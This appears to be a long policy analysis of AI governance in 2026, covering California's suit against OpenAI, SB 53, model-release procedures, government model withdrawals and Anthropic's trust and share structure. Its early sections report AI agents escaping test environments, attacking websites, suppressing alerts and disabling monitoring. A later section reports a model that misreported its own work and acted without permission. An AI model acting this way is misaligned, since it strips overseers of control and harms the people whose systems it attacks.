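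The unfair competition claim is mainly about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it wrote for handling its most dangerous models. OpenAI has already admitted that it did not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning during these tests, which supports this allegation.

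Bonta writes that OpenAI now claims it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In July, OpenAI had written that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. If Bonta is describing OpenAI's position correctly, the company's internal monitoring was weaker than its first statement suggested.

The most damaging allegation, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap could be less serious than it looks, because an agent that briefly reaches a blocked website and an agent that hacks a company might both count as a loss of control. Bonta says he cannot tell, because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

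Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). By his account, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes his account as an accusation of obstruction. A company may resist a subpoena it considers too broad, and a judge can settle the dispute, but OpenAI was withholding information from the official who supervises its parent charity.

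The nuisance claim will probably be harder to prove. The attack lasted about two and a half days but mainly affected one company, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Bonta also cites attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. Much of his argument concerns possible future harm. The state fears that escaped agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). A judge would have to decide how likely such harm must be before the testing itself counts as a nuisance.

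Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because a judge could enforce it for years.

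Half of any such penalty would fall on the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose beneficiaries Bonta is supposed to represent. There is still good reason to name the Foundation as a defendant, because its directors can require safer testing and a court can give orders directly only to organisations that are parties to the case.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. In an email quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. But the wider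 problem does not explain why OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents rather than 80, or why it promised the public more oversight than it provided.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If every honest report can be used against them in court, developers will be tempted to publish less. The state can limit this problem by penalising concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, and Bonta can use the gap between 80 and 27 to do that.

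### Why the state did not rely on the 2025 conditions

In their September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex. Fourteen months later, Bonta brought his first safety case against OpenAI without Delaware, using laws that apply regardless of OpenAI's mission.

The terms of the memorandum that OpenAI signed in 2025 suggest several reasons to use the Unfair Competition Law instead. The memorandum contains no fines, while the law offers penalties, repayment and a court order. The memorandum's most relevant condition, the mission-only rule for safety decisions, applies to directors, but employees made the known decisions to continue testing. To prove a breach, California would need to know what the directors had heard and why they acted as they did. For a deception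 claim, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what its staff did, without having to establish a director's motives.

Bonta may also have had a political reason. He presented the conditions as a success in 2025, and if he now alleged that OpenAI had broken them, people would ask whether he should have demanded stronger ones. Or he may be waiting for more evidence. In the current case his lawyers can ask for documents about what the Safety and Security Committee knew, which could support a later claim under the memorandum or charity law.

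Bonta gained less from the conditions than had seemed likely. They guarantee his office regular meetings with OpenAI's managers, but he says he still had to use a subpoena and got little from it. He could have brought almost the same case against Google or any other developer that isn't controlled by a charity. OpenAI's public promises about safety matter in this lawsuit because customers might have believed them, as they might believe a carmaker's advertisement.

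### Other states and the federal government

States with no authority over OpenAI's charity have also used consumer law. Florida sued in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first such case by a state. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, including to children. He also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which neither of California's claims does. A personal judgment would fall on the person who made the decisions, whereas a fine on a company mostly hurts its stockholders. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

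A coalition of 42 state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI. New York served a subpoena in June for records on advertising, user data, minors, older people and the company's internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, so it now has to explain these cases to prospective investors.

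The Federal Trade Commission's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic rest on its similar power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. All these officials are applying general consumer law to AI, partly because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, although both companies support one.

### SB 53 and the enforceable safety framework

California passed a law specifically to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, explains that it was the first law of its kind in the country.

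SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, their written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Before 2026, the state could act against a company for ignoring its framework only by showing that this amounted to deception or some other wrong. Under SB 53, the failure is itself a violation, and the state does not have to prove that a customer was misled or that anyone was hurt. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

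SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Nor may it use contracts to prevent such reports, which would rule out applying OpenAI's old exit agreements to them. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and inform their directors of the reports.

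SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or outside researchers, which could matter to the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. The law does not cover reports to METR, which Tomek Korbak dealt with. Mikita Balesni's talks with board members and senior executives are closer to what it protects. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so many of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would probably not qualify.

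In February 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation (Fortune, 2026). In September the group alleged at least three violations that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

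The September accusation depends on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no tiers in the documents published with any of these releases.

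OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the new framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had tested these models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. This is a fair answer for cyberattacks, which both frameworks cover, but not for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

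If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, OpenAI could owe up to $12 million for twelve violations. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, although a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules might worry customers and future stockholders. The Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. Hirst and Hossain report that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so his office may become better able to judge such accusations.

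SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that promises to test every model for loss of control and publish the score breaks the law if it releases a model without testing it, while a competitor that promises to consider the risk "where appropriate" probably would not break the law by doing the same.

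Some pressures discourage developers from weakening their rules. SB 53 specifies subjects that a framework must address and requires developers to publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. A company that visibly weakens its rules may also lose staff and customers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, which its older rules left out, so the law may have led OpenAI to make a new promise. But three releases later, OpenAI had not shown that it was keeping that promise, and it was describing the older document as the foundation of its work.

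## Who decides which models are released and to whom, 2026

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer chooses who approves a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate approves releases, and at Anthropic, senior managers normally do. Directors at both companies can overrule managers, but customers and people who were never given access cannot. In 2026 the US government also intervened, first to loosen Anthropic's limits on military use and later to take two of its models off the market.

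### From test result to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests for each and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.

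A model crosses the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group then needs a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

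The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The advisory group cannot hold up a launch, because the framework lets the leadership decide without it and gives it no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. If a member kept advising against releases, the leadership could decline to reappoint them when their term ended.

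The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is above the chief executive and can halt a release. By May 2026 it had formally requested two delays. The framework also lets the SSC demand reports and the full board reverse a decision. Employees have a weaker check, as they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A chief executive who ignored the group would therefore have trouble hiding it from the staff.

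All of these people depend on whoever runs the tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model crosses the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework did not yet specify adequate safeguards for such a model, but it required OpenAI to stop developing one until it did. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model crossed the threshold. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to do so. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not updated the framework, despite promising again in August, and that it had restarted its largest training run on 28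 August. OpenAI released Astra in September.

OpenAI did specify safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). But it wrote them when it already had the model and wanted to sell it, so they were easier to fit to the product than a standard written in advance would have been.

The advisory group's role also has little legal protection. Under SB 53, OpenAI relies on its newer Frontier Governance Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework does not make the group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether safeguards are sufficient. If the chief executive bypassed the group, California would probably have no case under SB 53.

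### From test result to launch at Anthropic

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeatedly since 2023. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before releasing it. The LTBT has no financial stake in the company and appoints a majority of its directors.

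In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all its deployed models together. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's own models add to the danger that already exists. Anthropic can therefore state that the industry's total risk is unacceptably high and still release a model. But if it justifies the release partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, the board and the trust must both approve.

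If three competitors already sell models that help with cyberattacks and Anthropic concludes that a fourth would make little difference, its managers cannot release the model on that argument alone. This gives the trustees a veto at the point where competition is most likely to weaken a company's standards. But they have the veto only if managers admit to relying on the argument. If the managers judge the overall risk acceptable, GovAI's special rule does not apply.

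Anthropic (2026) has since given the trustees more access to information. From 29 April the policy required the company to brief them regularly. It also let them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 of the policy, in force from 26 May, mainly revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they have also been able to make informal enquiries before deciding whether to report.

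| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and model tests |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Senior managers; the board and trust must also approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk |
| Who receives information | The SSC, which can demand more | The board and the trust, which can request outside review |
| Who can overrule | The SSC and the board | The board |

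The last entry for Anthropic follows from ordinary company law, under which directors can instruct managers. Its stock-market prospectus is less explicit about this. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any mandate for managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The trust could replace most of the directors, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, since one named committee can halt a release. Anthropic's trustees, on the other hand, do not help run the company whose reasoning they have to approve.

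### The defence department's demand for fewer limits

The first major dispute of 2026 was over how a customer could use a model it already had. The US defence department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

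The department held that elected governments and the law should set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add its own. This is a serious objection, because nobody elected Amodei and a general who depends on a model in wartime has good reason to worry about a vendor's terms of service. But a company may ordinarily decide what it sells, and the department could buy from someone else. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department that same month.

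On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's government contract mattered little to its finances, since the contract's full value was about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The designation was far more dangerous, because customers with defence work might have dropped Claude to protect their own contracts.

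Amodei answered publicly for Anthropic's refusal, and the government had to defend its response in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic could challenge the government before a judge, but a customer that Anthropic refuses usually has no comparable remedy.

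### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. In 2019 OpenAI had mostly withheld the full GPT-2 model from everyone, whereas Anthropic chose which organisations would get Mythos Preview first.

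Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model and offered up to $100 million in free use, but it gained a lot of publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology buyers. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were already major investors in Anthropic. They also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so there were good security reasons to include them. An outsider cannot easily separate those reasons from the commercial ones.

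In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a non-binding description of its plans that it would vet partners who needed different safeguards on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of what they wanted to do. This is the closest thing to published selection criteria. Both criteria are sensible but leave almost everything to the judgment of the person applying them. OpenAI's framework lists "trusted customer relationships" among the ways to establish that a user can safely have a dangerous capability, which gives an existing customer an advantage over an equally careful newcomer.

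Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. If so, they influenced an important decision without formally making it, and the company's managers remained responsible for it. The written requirement to brief trustees regularly took effect three weeks after the announcement, although they were evidently receiving information before then.

### The June withdrawal order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but after the withdrawal a company could hardly ignore the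 government's view of a model. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Congress gave the department export controls to protect national security and foreign policy, so the order formally rested on those grounds. A customer cannot tell from those grounds which ability of the models was too dangerous, or what had changed by 1 July. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

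The 19-day withdrawal must have cost Anthropic well under $2.4 billion, roughly its revenue from all products over that period, since customers could still use older Claude models. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter growth at 45%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Businesses that had built products on the two withdrawn models also bore costs, and competitors had nearly three weeks to win them over.

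Anthropic could tell those customers that it had no choice, but the department, which made the decision, did not owe them an explanation. Even a company that receives such an order has limited recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The company could still bring a constitutional claim, but few such claims would be resolved within 19 days.

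The government may have had a sound reason for the order. It can have secret intelligence about how an adversary plans to use a model, and if the danger is real, it cannot wait for a trial. However, the same power would let officials punish a company they disliked, and this administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February. Unless the government gives its reasons, nobody outside it can tell whether it is responding to a danger or punishing a company.

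### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe.

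Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is hard to know where that bar was, because neither fault belongs to the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks most closely. The Preparedness Framework treats deception as evidence against a highly capable model's safeguards, but it sets no level at which OpenAI must cancel a release. The people involved appear to have used their judgment, and on the published facts they used it well, but a different chief executive could see the same results and launch the model.

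Because of the decision, OpenAI lost an October launch and whatever it had spent preparing the model, and the news came out the evening before its annual developer conference. But it kept selling its earlier models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so many customers would have wanted OpenAI to fix it. Safety and profit conflict more sharply when a model is dangerous because it does exactly what a paying customer asks.

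*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. These pressures may have given the company more reason than usual to be seen as cautious.

Jain publicly attributed the decision to OpenAI's high safety standards. She advises on such decisions, but under the framework the chief executive or a delegate makes them. OpenAI did not say in its explanation who had made this one or whether the SSC had reviewed the results. If the committee pressed for the cancellation, that would be strong evidence of its influence.

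### Whether restricted access protects the public

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra treated all customers alike. Limited releases are harder to judge because they give some people a capability that others lack. The best argument for them comes from computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period for defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. If everyone receives the model on the same day, defenders may have thousands of flaws to repair, and an attacker needs only one that they haven't reached.

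This argument is strongest for organisations that maintain shared software. If Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw in an operating system, hundreds of millions of people are safer, including those who will never have access to the model. The argument is weaker for a bank that uses the model to secure its own network. The bank's customers benefit, but a smaller competitor keeps the same weaknesses and may become the easier target. A company that wanted to protect the public as a whole would therefore favour maintainers of shared software and make a particular effort to reach hospitals and local governments that cannot afford large security teams.

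The argument for restricting a model to give defenders a head start also weakens over time. Once other developers sell a similar model, attackers can get the capability elsewhere, and continued restriction mainly disadvantages the defenders who were left out. OpenAI calls the window temporary. The restriction should end when the head start does, but a company that benefits from exclusive relationships has a reason to keep it in place longer.

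Critics of restricted access worry less about any one decision than about the power to choose who gets access. A company could use that power to reward its investors or largest customers, and a government could use it to favour contractors that support its policies. This could happen without bad faith, because people tend to trust those they already know. Most of the named partners in the Mythos launch were obvious choices, so the launch does not prove favouritism. But it shows that favouritism would be difficult to detect, because the organisations with the best reason to complain cannot compare their applications with the successful ones.

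The more promising remedy for favouritism is to limit the discretion of whoever grants access. Making every model available to everyone would remove the favouritism, but it would create a worse problem when a model can break into well-protected systems.

### What a fair procedure would need

A fair procedure would start with published criteria. For a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, these might include what software the applicant maintains, how many people depend on it, and whether the applicant can keep the model secure. How much the applicant already spends with the developer should not count. Publishing the criteria would help some attackers pose as defenders, so the developer could disclose what its identity checks are meant to establish but keep the checks themselves secret.

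An applicant should also receive an answer by a fixed date, with reasons specific enough to act on. For example, a small company that maintains software for hospital laboratories can fix its weak login security if that is the stated reason for refusal. But if it hears nothing for six months, it may lose the chance to use the model to secure its software before attackers have a similar one.

Restrictions on who can use a model need a time limit. For example, a developer could restrict access for 90 days and then have to widen it or publish a new justification. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could approve each extension, and their decisions would be made public. The deadline should prompt a review rather than an automatic release, because the model may still be dangerous after 90 days.

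A refused applicant needs to be able to appeal to someone who did not make the first decision and does not earn money from sales. OpenAI already has a procedure for resolving disputes with the independent assessors working inside the company, and could create a simpler version for access decisions. The appeal body would need the power to grant access, or the developer could ignore its decisions.

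Appeals would take time and money, and thousands of rejected applicants could overwhelm a small panel. The developer could reserve full appeals for organisations that maintain critical systems and give other applicants a quicker second review. Products without dangerous capabilities would need neither, since customers can choose another supplier.

A government order needs the same protections in a different form. The Commerce Department should be able to withdraw a model immediately in an emergency and keep intelligence sources secret. It could publish the general reason and give the company the full evidence under security rules. The order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge with access to that evidence extended it. Under this rule, the department would have had to justify the June withdrawal to a judge by 26 June, five days before the models returned.

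## Anthropic's trust, from its design to the stock-market listing, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) goes back to the company's first year, 2021. Its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and must approve some of its model releases. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust but also created a special share that gives its seven founders most of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide.

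### Why the founders added a trust

Anthropic first described the trust in detail in 2023 and based its reasoning on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that protect them, but the public can't, because it has no contract with an AI company. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks and threats to humanity as a whole, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up.

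An ordinary company handles such risks badly because only its stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, who often receive shares as part of their pay. Becoming a PBC let the directors weigh the public's interests too but, as Anthropic acknowledged, did not make them answer to anyone new or give them a reason to favour the public. The founders therefore wanted people with no money at stake to choose most of the board.

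Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business. It argued that commercial success and public benefit usually go together, because revenue helps pay for safety research on the most advanced models. The trust was meant for rare decisions with extreme consequences. It could, for example, make sure managers had reason to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first on the market.

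Because OpenAI's founders had relied on a charity to protect their mission, two state attorneys general later had a say in the company's restructuring. Anthropic's assets do not belong to a charity, so neither attorney general has that kind of authority over it.

### The 2023 design

An early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses. When its third major round closed, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Investors in that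 round and later ones received their own board seat.

Anthropic gave two reasons for introducing the trust's power gradually. It wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and it thought a young company often works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects more people and needs more checks. Both reasons are sensible, but the gradual introduction left the founders and investors in charge while Anthropic became one of the leading AI developers.

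The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees were to elect their own successors for one-year terms. The first five were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; the nonprofit leaders Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Zach Robinson; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Because the trustees choose their own successors, management cannot easily pack the trust, but no outsider can vote them out if they become too deferential to the company.

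The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, so they do not have to put the mission first. OpenAI's directors accepted a stricter rule in 2025, when they agreed to ignore stockholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security.

Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust cannot veto these actions, but notice gives it time to press the board to stop them, or to replace the directors it elected.

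*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe to protect stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time.

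Critics focused on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees who know that investors can abolish the trust may hesitate to use its powers in the conflicts it was created for. Without some protection for investors, however, five trustees with no money at stake could ruin the company through bad judgment, and investors might not have put in billions of dollars.

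The charter protected the trust more than these critics had been able to confirm. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required a stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the directors to change its provisions on the trust. On a board of seven that meant six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have to agree. In October 2026 loops found that the charter didn't let anyone convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Any power to end the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

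### Slow appointments and an unpublished agreement

The trust was slow to use its main power, which was to elect directors. The first it elected, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, although the original timetable called for one in 2023. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the trust had filled four of the board's seven seats.

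That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps resigned on 22 May; loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. By 7 October the trust had still not replaced him. A good candidate without competing interests may be hard to find, but the delay left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

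During those months Anthropic prepared the special share that would give its founders control of the stockholder vote. A fourth trust director might well have supported it. But the founders and the investors' director could have won a vote on an ordinary matter even if every director the trust had elected objected, which the trust was supposed to prevent.

By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust and left. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it published a statement from Robinson, a departing trustee, who praised the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit. Robinson had observed them closely, so his opinion carries some weight, but it is not evidence that the trust could have stopped Anthropic's leaders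 if they had behaved differently.

Outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without the trust agreement. loops also pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that might require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. Nineteen days after that complaint, Anthropic filed its plans for the listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission and attached the agreements governing the trust and the founders' share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them among 33 exhibits. Anthropic had described the trust as an experiment in 2023, three years before investors, employees and the public could read its rules.

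### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its founders from outside stockholders. In September, the company asked its existing stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

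The founders needed special stock because they owned so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founding chief executive taking a company public. The other six founders owned roughly equal amounts. Without extra votes, they would have depended on outside stockholders' support from the first day of trading.

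Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
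| F | One share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | One share, held by the trust | No | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one in September without changing the trust's powers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. At the offer price of $83, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion and the whole company about $1.4 trillion.

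### Counting the votes

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general stockholder vote fills the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that one of the trust's four appointments requires additional approval. A refusal would leave the trust with three directors on the board until it found an acceptable candidate.

If the founders nominated three directors and every Class A share were voted against them, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The real margin would be wider, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 15% of that class excluding the business partners' non-voting stock. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that their Class A votes would not normally change any result. Issuing more shares would not help the public, because the founders' 50.1%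 is fixed.

Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not, so investors have lost the only seat they controlled. The founders and the trust together choose the entire board.

If at least four of the seven founders agree, they decide how to cast the founders' entire share, 50.1% of the votes. If no majority agrees, the founders' votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. With seven founders voting yes or no, a tie can occur only if someone abstains, but ties would become more likely if one founder left.

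The founders' share ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four because its share does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

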